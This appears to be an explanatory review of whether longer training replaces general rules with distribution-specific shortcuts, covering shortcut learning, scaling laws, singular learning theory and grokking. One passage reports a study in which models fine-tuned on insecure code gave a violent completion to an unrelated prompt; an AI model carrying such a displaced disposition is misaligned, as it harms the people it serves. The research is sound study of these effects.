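# Whether Longer Training Replaces General Heuristics with Distribution-Specific Shortcuts

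## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Developers track progress with the training loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the examples. The loss usually keeps falling with more training on the same kind of data, but it doesn't show whether the network has learned a rule that works more widely than its old one or swapped a rule that works widely for one that works only on that kind of data. Researchers disagree about which of these happens, and when. The answer matters for AI safety because developers train models to behave well in a limited set of situations and then release them into others.

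### Loss, stages and distributions

A language model is a network that predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the objective as a sum over all positions i of

log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

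where uᵢ is the token that actually comes next, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the weights. Training pushes this sum up. The loss is the same quantity with its sign flipped, usually averaged over tokens, so lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token; at nine tenths the loss is 0.11.

Training happens in stages. In pre-training, developers start from random weights and train on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues from those weights on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a second model or an automatic check scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family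 of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, then 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the models can handle. Fine-tuning, tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning followed. For the larger model, the stages before fine-tuning took about 47 days and the rest about nine.

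The Olmo team also released its checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Most of what is known about the effect of training duration comes from running the same test on early and late checkpoints. However, developers normally make weight adjustments smaller as a run proceeds, so a checkpoint from the middle differs from a model whose training was planned to end there. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that this makes losses measured mid-run too high.

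The training distribution is the statistical source of the training examples. It is fixed if it doesn't change during training. Real pre-training only approximates this, since developers often begin with general web text and move toward mathematics and code later. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, avoid this problem by using only checkpoints from the stage when the text comes from one mixture in random order. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is later put in.

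### Two rules that agree on all the training data

The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who illustrate it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, stars were at the top right or bottom left, and moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify any picture made this way by either shape or position. A star at the top left would show which rule it had learned, because the shape rule gives "star" and the position rule gives "moon". The network had learned the position rule, and it did no better than guessing on pictures where position no longer predicted the category.

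The position rule is a shortcut because it scores well on the training distribution by using a cue that fails elsewhere. The shape rule is a general heuristic, meaning a rule that also works, at least roughly, outside the training distribution. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines shortcuts in language models as correlations in the training data that may not hold at test time.

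Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on where it is used later. If all future pictures kept stars and moons in their corners, the position rule would be fine. Geirhos and colleagues grant that which solution is "intended" depends on who is judging. Anyone who claims that training made a model less general therefore has to say which situations outside the training distribution it was tested on.

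Language models take shortcuts of the same kind. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned small models to label film reviews as positive or negative, and put the negative training reviews in capitals and the positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training reviews carried this cue, Llama 3.2 1B labelled 49.0% of ordinary reviews correctly, which is about chance, compared with 93.2% when none did.

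D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named the more general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same score on held-out examples from the training distribution. If those models behave differently on other data, the held-out score is not enough to identify the best one, and which model the procedure returns is arbitrary. They tested this on production-grade systems for images, medical scans, text and health records, changing only details such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. Held-out scores stayed about the same, but results on tests of behavior outside the training distribution varied more. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, trace such differences to the internal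 algorithms that networks develop, since two networks can match on the training set and still compute their answers in different ways.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the shortcut does fit the data better. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink partly reflects the doctor's judgment, which may rest on information missing from the image, so the best possible predictor on that data has to use the ink.

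The effect of longer training depends partly on whether the shortcut fits the training data better than the general rule. If it fits strictly better, reducing the loss further means relying on it more. If the two fit equally well, lowering the loss does not require switching between them, and any change with more training must come from something else, such as a tendency of the training procedure to favor simple solutions. In Singh's reviews, one training example in a hundred lacked the cue, so a rule based on the words could have scored slightly better than one based on capitals. The Llama model still did not end up with the word-based rule after three passes over the data, and the result does not show whether it would have after thirty.

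### Why this is not overfitting

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new examples from the same distribution. The classical sign is a test loss that rises while the training loss keeps falling, and the classical remedy is to stop training at that point. A shortcut doesn't produce this sign. The position rule, for example, works on every new picture made the same way as the training pictures, so the test loss on that distribution stays low.

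Overfitting in this sense also requires a limited supply of examples. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on fewer tokens than their dataset contained, and they note that the smoothed training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The two are therefore equal on average, so no gap develops between them. A network could still switch from shape to position, or back, under these conditions, and if the two rules give the same loss, neither loss curve would show the switch.

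### Four things called longer training

"Longer training" in its cleanest sense means training on more fresh samples from one fixed source. No example repeats, which rules out overfitting, so any change in the model's behavior comes from more optimization and more data from that source.

Longer training can also mean repeated passes over the same examples, called epochs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that several epochs help a language model, with diminishing returns. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and found that the returns can turn negative. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds a penalty of P·R·N/U to the loss on held-out text, where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters,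 U the number of distinct tokens and P a fitted constant. The penalty is therefore greater for larger models and smaller data sets. This is overfitting in the strict sense, and it can happen alongside a change in the rule the model uses, so experiments with repeated data have to distinguish the two.

In pre-training, "longer" usually means past the compute-optimal budget. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to split a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more data. From over 400 training runs they fitted the formula

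L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N parameters and D tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the costs of too small a model and too little data. Computation is roughly 6ND, so with a fixed budget one can only buy more of N by giving up some D. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The fits put α and β close together, and if they are equal, then D/N works out to (B/A)^(1/α), the same ratio at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the numbers: with exponents near 0.35, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, hence 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the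 same computation.

Training past this ratio is called overtraining. The name is slightly misleading, because the loss has no turning point at 20 tokens per parameter. The term B/D^β keeps shrinking, although a larger model would have made better use of the same computation. Developers overtrain on purpose because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on AI models, explains that once running a model makes up much of its cost, training a smaller one on more tokens saves money. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A table from Epoch AI puts the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 214 tokens per parameter and Qwen2.5-32B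 at 554. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent models with downloadable weights were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

In fine-tuning, longer training means training past task convergence, the point where the model has learned nearly all of the target task. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and saved checkpoints during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, so most of that run was longer training. In reinforcement learning, the term is looser and means keeping a run going, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3.1 Think, with better scores as a result. The tasks and scoring may stay fixed in such a run, but the model learns from its own answers, which change as it trains.

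Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the others. In one of Lovelace and colleagues' runs, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained on the same 500 million tokens three times. The run repeated data, but it used less than one token per parameter, far too few to count as overtraining in the Chinchilla sense.

### Three outcomes that people run together

Suppose a model comes out of longer training worse at something other than its training task. At least three different things could have happened.

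Specialization is a change from a solution that works widely to one that encodes the particular training tasks. To show it, researchers test successive checkpoints, without changing their weights, on cases where the general rule and the specialized rule give different answers. Performance on the training distribution should hold or improve while performance on those cases falls. A widening gap between the two is weaker evidence, because the gap can grow with little decline on those cases. Singh trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with word overlap as the shortcut. As the share of training examples that fit the shortcut rose, the gap grew sharply, but mostly because scores on shortcut-friendly examples went up, while scores on balanced examples dropped only modestly.

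Fragility is an increased sensitivity of a model's abilities to later changes in its weights. A fragile model may pass every test of specialization, because its abilities are intact until someone changes the weights. To measure fragility, researchers apply a change of equal size to each checkpoint and compare the damage. Springer and colleagues did this by adding random noise of a set magnitude to the weights, and separately by fine-tuning each checkpoint with the same step size. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary web text. Their unmodified models kept improving with more pre-training, so a drop after fine-tuning is poor evidence that pre-training itself had narrowed the models' abilities.

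Displacement is the replacement of one broad disposition by another, and it shows up on prompts unrelated to the training task. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their models 240 unfinished sentences on topics such as power, deception and violence, and compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models fine-tuned on secure code. One sentence began with a betrayal of trust. The secure-code DeepSeek model's completion was to end the friendship, while the insecure-code model's was to go after the betrayer with a gun. Specialization in code alone gives no particular reason to expect the violent completion. Distinguishing displacement from general decay requires the comparison model and a change that runs in a consistent direction across unrelated topics.

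### Three positions

The first position is that longer training ends in specialization. On this view, training balances how well a solution fits the data against how complex it is (the loss-complexity tradeoff). When data are scarce, the tradeoff favors a general rule, which is simple but approximate. With more data, it favors whatever solution fits the training distribution most exactly.

The opposite position is that longer training replaces shortcuts with general rules, because networks learn shortcuts quickly and general rules later. An example is grokking, in which a network's performance on new examples jumps long after it has fitted its training examples.

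A third position, which Wen and colleagues defend for pre-training, is that duration matters less than data and capacity. They argue that general and shallow rules compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the model's size and the data it has recently trained on determine which kind it uses to answer at a given moment.

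## The case that longer training ends in specialization

There are two things to explain if longer training ends in specialization: why a network first learns a general rule when a specialized one fits its training data better, and why it later drops the general rule. A bias toward simple solutions explains only the first, and better fit explains only the second. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) combines these explanations through the loss-complexity tradeoff, which weighs a solution's error on the training data against its complexity. The paper offers this tradeoff as the reason small transformers (the type of network behind language models) first solved regression problems by a general method and later by one tied to the training problems.

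The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different parameter settings give the same function. Neural networks are models of this kind. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and revises those probabilities as data arrive, instead of choosing a single set. The argument is exact for Bayesian learning, but nobody trains large networks this way, and the main objection to the argument is based on that difference.

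### How much weight a region gets

Let w be one setting of all the network's weights, and let ℓₙ(w) be its average loss on n training examples. Because the loss is a negative log-probability, exp(−nℓₙ(w)) is the probability that the network gives to all n right answers together. A prior φ(w) expresses how plausible each setting was before any data, often as a bell curve around zero for every weight. For a region U of the space of weights, define

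Zₙ(U) = ∫ exp(−nℓₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over all w in U.

The posterior weight of U is the probability that Bayesian learning gives to the region after n examples. It is the region's share of the total:

pₙ(U) = Zₙ(U) / Zₙ(W)

where W is the whole space. A region can have a large share because it contains weights that fit very well, or because it contains a great many weights that fit almost as well. A single perfect setting surrounded by bad ones contributes almost nothing to the integral.

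Watanabe's expansion separates these two contributions. If u is the best-fitting setting in U, then under certain technical conditions

−log Zₙ(U) = n·ℓₙ(u) + λ(u)·log n + smaller terms

with natural logarithms throughout. The left side is called the free energy, and a region with lower free energy has more posterior weight. The term n·ℓₙ(u) is the total misfit, which grows in proportion to the number of examples. The number λ(u) is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and its term grows much more slowly. Going from a thousand examples to a million multiplies n by 1,000 but only doubles log n.

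Roughly, log n appears because fewer settings matter as n grows. A setting whose loss is ε above the minimum has e^(−nε) times the weight of the best setting, so after n examples only settings within about 1/n of the minimum loss still matter. The complexity term measures how much volume this excludes.

### What the LLC measures

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the LLC, λ, through the volume V(ε) of settings near u whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Setting ε = 1/n makes the volume proportional to n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is λ·log n plus a constant.

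They give two examples with only two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero along both axes, the area with loss below ε is proportional to ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. Halving ε halves the area in the first example but reduces it by only 16% in the second. λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time ε halves.

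In a model where every parameter independently affects the output, the LLC (λ) is half the number of parameters. It is usually smaller in a neural network, because many combinations of weights can change without affecting the output. An LLC gap of 50 between two solutions is therefore equivalent to about 100 parameters that each independently affect the output. The LLC also depends on the network's architecture and the data, so a rule that people find simple may not have a low LLC.

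### When the better-fitting solution takes over

Suppose u is a simple solution with the higher loss and v is a complex solution with the lower loss, with regions U and V around them. Let Δλ = λ(v) − λ(u) be the complexity gap and Δℓ = ℓ(u) − ℓ(v) the loss gap, so that both are positive. Subtracting one expansion from the other, and assuming that the smaller terms cancel, gives the log-odds of the simple solution against the complex one:

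log [pₙ(U) / pₙ(V)] ≈ Δλ·log n − n·Δℓ

The simple solution has more weight as long as this is positive, which means as long as

n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state this condition. Once the complex solution pulls ahead, it stays ahead, because n/log n keeps rising when n is above 3.

For example, if the LLC gap is 50 and the loss gap is 0.001 per sample, their ratio is 50,000, and n/log n reaches that value near n = 670,000. Halving the loss gap doubles the ratio to 100,000 and moves the switch to about 1.42 million samples, slightly more than twice as late. The switch is also abrupt, because the odds change exponentially with the log-odds. The odds are about two trillion to one for the simple solution at 640,000 samples and more than 500 billion to one against it at 700,000. In the theory, this switch is called a Bayesian phase transition.

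A solution that exploits the peculiarities of a fixed training distribution will fit it better than one that doesn't. Carroll and colleagues make this point precisely for their regression problems, where a predictor can lower its expected loss on any finite set of training tasks by specializing to them, though its loss on other tasks rises. Storing the peculiarities plausibly takes parameters that a general rule doesn't need. If so, the specialized solution is more complex than the general rule but slightly more accurate on the training distribution. It must then eventually get more weight, however small the loss gap, because the gap in loss is multiplied by n and the gap in complexity only by log n.

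The theory also implies an order for successive switches. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) shows that, ignoring constant terms, each switch must add more complexity per unit of loss reduction than the one before. Training therefore starts with patterns that reduce loss a lot for little added complexity, and later moves to details that add a lot of complexity and reduce loss only slightly. Widely valid regularities seem likely to be learned early, and quirks of one dataset late. I think this is the best reason to expect specialization in the late part of a long run in particular.

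Pre-training uses so much data that fit far outweighs simplicity. At the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pre-training, a solution with an LLC one million lower than another's would remain favored only if the other fit better by less than about 0.000005 per token. This figure is only a rough guide, because the theory requires independent samples and neighboring tokens are not independent. Still, on this account, a more complex solution with almost any real improvement in fit should have replaced the simpler one by then, provided the network can represent it.

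### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

Mathematicians know the exact LLC for only a few kinds of model. For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. Starting from the trained weights w*, their sampler takes small steps that lower the loss on random batches of data, adds random noise at each step, and pulls the weights back toward w* so that they stay in its neighborhood. The estimate is

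λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*).

A simple solution tolerates the disturbance, so its loss rises little and its estimate is low.

The LLC estimates matched the known values in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, with up to 100 million parameters. For ResNet18, an image classifier, nobody knows the true value, so Lau and colleagues compare only networks trained in similar ways. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all went with a lower LLC and better accuracy on test images, although the training loss fell to zero in most runs. The training procedure therefore affects complexity separately from the amount of data, and the log-odds formula has no term for it. The estimates also depend on how well the sampler explores the neighborhood, and *From Global to Local* (2025) proposes a benchmark for such samplers.

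### Which rule is the simple one

Nothing in the derivation refers to generality. It predicts specialization only if the general rule has the lower LLC and also fits the training data slightly worse. Other combinations give other predictions:

| The general rule, compared with the specialized one | Prediction as n grows |
| --- | --- |
| Simpler, fits slightly worse | General first, specialized later |
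| More complex, fits slightly better | Specialized first, general later |
| Simpler, fits equally well | General throughout, by a growing margin |
| More complex, fits equally well | Specialized throughout, by a growing margin |

The star-and-moon example from Geirhos and colleagues probably belongs in the last row. Shape and position predicted the category equally well in training, and position looks like the easier rule to encode. If the position rule has a lower LLC than the shape rule, training on more pictures of the same kind would only strengthen the shortcut.

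In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second row. They extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of loss, and trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. In a typical training run, the mouse at first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 trained networks, the average LLC estimate was about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and regret dropped at each change.

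Going to the corner is a shortcut and going to the cheese is the general rule, so longer training made these networks more general. It did so through the same tradeoff that is supposed to produce specialization. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that most often gave two clean transitions, so their result shows that this sequence can happen but not how common it is. They also note that if the cheese is always in the corner during training, the corner rule has no disadvantage, and networks trained this way keep going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

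When two solutions fit equally well, the loss terms cancel and the LLC determines which one the posterior favors (*Patterning*, 2026). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) applies this to grokking in small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Averaged over 100 runs, the LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved, which fits a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one. The paper's algebra supports less clearly the idea that the general solution is simpler. With the first layer frozen, the memorizing solution has an LLC of at most pK/2, where p is the modulus and K is the number of neurons. The generic value for the general solution is K(3p − 1)/2, which is larger unless the trained network effectively uses fewer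 than about a third of its neurons.

In grokking, the network sees the same examples repeatedly, so n stays fixed while training continues, and the formula can't predict when a switch will come. Cullen and colleagues therefore don't equate sample size with training time. They use the theory to predict which solution is favored and treat the timing as a matter of training dynamics. The specialization argument's prediction of a switch at some critical n likewise concerns fresh samples from one source, and it doesn't carry over directly to repeated passes over a fixed dataset.

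### A network small enough to check

The expansion holds for large n, but the theory doesn't say how large n must be. Chen and colleagues tested this on the toy model of superposition, a network that compresses six input numbers into two and reconstructs all six. Only one input is nonzero at a time. The network represents each input as an arrow in the plane, and many of its solutions arrange the arrows as a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the inputs, and a hexagon represents all six.

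Chen and colleagues calculated a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7 for the pentagon, compared with 0.04819 and 8.5 for the hexagon. The hexagon's LLC is 1.5 higher because it constrains three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds one half to the LLC.

With these numbers, the log-odds formula puts the switch near n = 445. Chen and colleagues predicted 601 because they kept a term that the usual version drops. Their prior gives less probability to large weights, and the hexagon needs larger weights, which raises its free energy by about 2.75 relative to the pentagon's. When they sampled from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each value of n, the hexagon became more common than the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700.

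So the theory predicted a real switch at only a few hundred samples, but the terms it neglected affected the sample size at which the switch came. These terms matter less as n grows and more when the gaps in loss and LLC are small. In the example with an LLC gap of 50, a constant of 100 in favor of the simple solution would delay the switch from about 670,000 samples to about 780,000. Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior can delay or remove a switch, and Carroll and colleagues note that lower-order terms can produce switches toward lower complexity. Nobody knows how large these terms are for a language model.

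The toy model tests whether training moves from simple solutions to more accurate ones. It does not test whether general rules are the simple ones, since the hexagon is just a better solution to the same problem.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

In practice, developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on that batch. Training therefore follows a single path through the space of weights, and to get from one region to another it must pass through the weights in between. A Bayesian posterior covers the whole space at once, so its probability can shift between regions regardless of what separates them. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) found that its Bayesian theory agreed with networks trained by Adam, a popular variant of SGD, but the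 agreement relied on filtering out runs that had got stuck in poor solutions.

Applying the formula to ordinary training therefore requires an extra assumption. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that SGD finds weights the posterior favors, and that its preference at training step t matches the posterior's at some sample size n that grows with t.

Chen and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern of falling loss and rising complexity in the toy model. They started SGD near a four-sided solution with high loss and trained on 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC, which measures complexity, jumped at each drop. The flat periods matched polygons the researchers had already classified. But they never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior favors the hexagon at 1,000 examples.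 They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that if SGD jumps from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same jump at some sample size. Their analysis supports this for most of the jumps they saw and is inconclusive for two. The argument for specialization depends on the converse, that if the posterior jumps, SGD will too. The pentagon and the hexagon are a counterexample, at least for the training times tested.

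Later work has narrowed the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD without closing it. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, but cites Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where the weights can reach some low-loss areas more easily than others. The long-run distribution they derive is a tempered posterior, meaning a posterior with its probabilities sharpened or flattened, in this case according to how accessible each area is. They then trained many copies of a small network and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD's distribution over the clusters differed from the posterior's, but the two nearly matched after correcting for accessibility.

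That is encouraging, but some of the agreement comes from fitting, because they chose the scale of the correction by comparing the theory with the SGD results. Their derivation also assumes that training has reached a steady state and that the LLC is roughly constant within the region. But a model that switches between a general and a specialized solution moves between regions with different LLCs. The theory also does not fully cover Adam.

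*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) treats the case where the loss is already zero. Gradient descent with added noise drifts toward more degenerate regions, where more directions leave the loss unchanged, and the drift becomes extremely strong close to them. Elliott and colleagues saw something similar in the mouse experiment, where the LLC estimate gradually fell after the network had learned to go straight to the cheese. Further training thus seems to simplify the solution once the loss can fall no further, and to favor complex, specialized solutions only while they still offer a better fit.

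Researchers who use the LLC mostly work around the lack of an established link between the Bayesian posterior and SGD. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighborhood of each point on the training path as its own small Bayesian model. This approach can measure how complex a checkpoint is, but it can't predict where training will go next. Elliott and colleagues likewise call the exact relation between the posterior and SGD an open challenge.

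The formula's long-run prediction also goes further than the evidence, because it implies that a general solution with even slightly higher loss must always give way eventually. Some of Carroll and colleagues' networks, those trained on the most varied tasks, never left the general method. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons but could not tell which is right: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference between Bayesian learning and SGD.

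## The case that longer training replaces shortcuts with general rules

Under the loss-complexity tradeoff, longer training can move a network toward either the general rule or the shortcut, depending on which is simpler. The case for generalization is based on the claim that the shortcut is usually simpler. For example, comparing two sentences word by word is easier than working out what they mean, and detecting grass is easier than detecting a cow. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. So a network should learn the shortcut early and the general rule later, provided that the shortcut gives wrong answers on some of the training data.

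Suppose a cue points to the right answer on 90% of training examples and the network uses nothing else. The lowest average loss it can reach is 0.325, which it gets by giving the cue's answer a probability of 0.9. However long it trains, the network can get below that only by using other features, and a rule that is always right can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. But if the cue is right on 99.9% of examples, the lowest loss it allows is already 0.008, so a better rule can reduce the loss very little.

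### Word overlap in fine-tuned models

The best-known test of this idea uses natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence made only of words from the first usually follows from it, so a model can score well by comparing words. In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, a test set in which the words nearly always overlap but the second sentence follows only half the time. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". Models fine-tuned on MNLI, a standard set of 392,702 sentence pairs, did badly on the cases where the second sentence doesn't follow.

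Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, looked at what happens when fine-tuning continues. They compared models after one pass and after six passes over the training data, taking the median of six runs. The base models have about 110 million parameters and the large ones about 355 million. These are their results for inference, as percentages of correct answers:

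| Model | Passes | Ordinary MNLI test | HANS, overlap gives the right answer | HANS, overlap misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
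| RoBERTa large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

RoBERTa base is the clearest case. Its accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 9.7% to 76.8%, with almost no loss on the others. The ordinary test score rose by only 1.2 points, too little to reveal the change. Bandel and colleagues conclude that models adopt the overlap heuristic early in fine-tuning and abandon it later.

BERT base is weak evidence that longer training replaces shortcuts with general rules, because a model can lose a shortcut without learning a general rule. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic by the accuracy gap between the two halves of HANS, which shrank from 93.7 to 18.5 points. But average accuracy over the two halves rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%, and guessing gives 50%. The model no longer predicted that nearly every hypothesis followed from its premise, but it hadn't learned to tell which ones did.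 The pattern is clearer in a BERT with 11 million parameters, whose gap fell from 91.3 to 28.4 points while its average stayed at 49.5%.

The effect also varies by task. For paraphrase detection, Bandel and colleagues used pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", which share all their words but differ in meaning. On these misleading pairs, ELECTRA large improved from 23.9% to 42.0% and RoBERTa large from 19.0% to 23.9%, but both were still wrong more often than right. When the task was to judge whether a passage answers a question, ELECTRA's scores on the misleading cases changed by less than one point in either size. When RoBERTa had to pick out the answer from the passage, its gap widened slightly. ELECTRA large relied more on overlap halfway through the first pass, so some of the improvement may have come before the first measurement.

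Longer training here means repeated passes over the same examples. Fewer than one MNLI example in a thousand contradicts the heuristic, and over six passes the model trains on each of these exceptions six times. The step size also fell steadily during training, so smaller steps may explain part of the change.

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) found what looks like the opposite trend, with more fine-tuning data producing the shortcut. They fine-tuned BERT large on between 25 and 16,000 MNLI examples, then trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the model's internal activations. Before fine-tuning, the classifier scored about the same on MNLI and HANS pairs (59% and 61%). It scored 73% on MNLI and 58% on HANS after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, and 86% and 72% after 16,000. The model's own answers on HANS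 stayed near chance.

The two results are compatible. Five passes over 16,000 examples make 80,000, about a fifth of what Bandel and colleagues' models had processed at their first measurement. BERT plausibly starts without the heuristic, acquires it within several thousand examples, and loses some of it after hundreds of thousands. But nobody has measured this whole sequence in one run with one method, and Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux varied the number of distinct examples rather than the number of passes.

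In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) added an artificial token matching the label to the start of 80% of the training examples, then estimated how much two small models relied on it over five training passes. Reliance peaked around the third pass. A later decline would fit the pattern in which models adopt a shortcut and then abandon it, but Dhayalkar reads continued change after that point as a possible shift toward brittle cues. Two passes after the peak are too few to tell which reading is right.

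### Grokking in modular addition

The most dramatic late improvements come from grokking, a sudden jump in accuracy on new problems late in training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of algorithmically generated problems. In some cases, the jump took accuracy on new problems from chance to perfect. *Grokking* also reports that smaller training sets required more optimization before the jump.

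In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. Their one-layer transformer received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It trained for 40,000 steps, each using the same 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Accuracy on these pairs quickly reached 100%. Accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about step 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

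The final network adds numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face. It turns a number a into the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. Trigonometric identities then give the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. For each possible answer c, the network computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 when c is correct. A single k separates neighboring answers poorly. With k = 1, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the cosines for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

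Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the final algorithm uses, they could look for it at earlier steps. They removed those frequencies from the output to see how much the network's training answers depended on them, and separately removed everything else to see how well the algorithm worked alone. This divided training into three phases:

- Memorization, up to step 1,400. The network fits the training pairs without using the final frequencies.
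- Circuit formation, from step 1,400 to 9,400. The answers to training pairs depend more and more on the angle algorithm, although neither the training loss nor the test loss moves.
- Cleanup, from step 9,400 to 14,000. The memorized answers disappear from the weights, and the test loss drops suddenly.

So the jump in test accuracy comes after the network has built the general algorithm. A developer watching only the two loss curves would have seen no sign of progress for 8,000 steps. This is strong evidence that a network can keep changing how it computes its answers after the loss has almost stopped falling.

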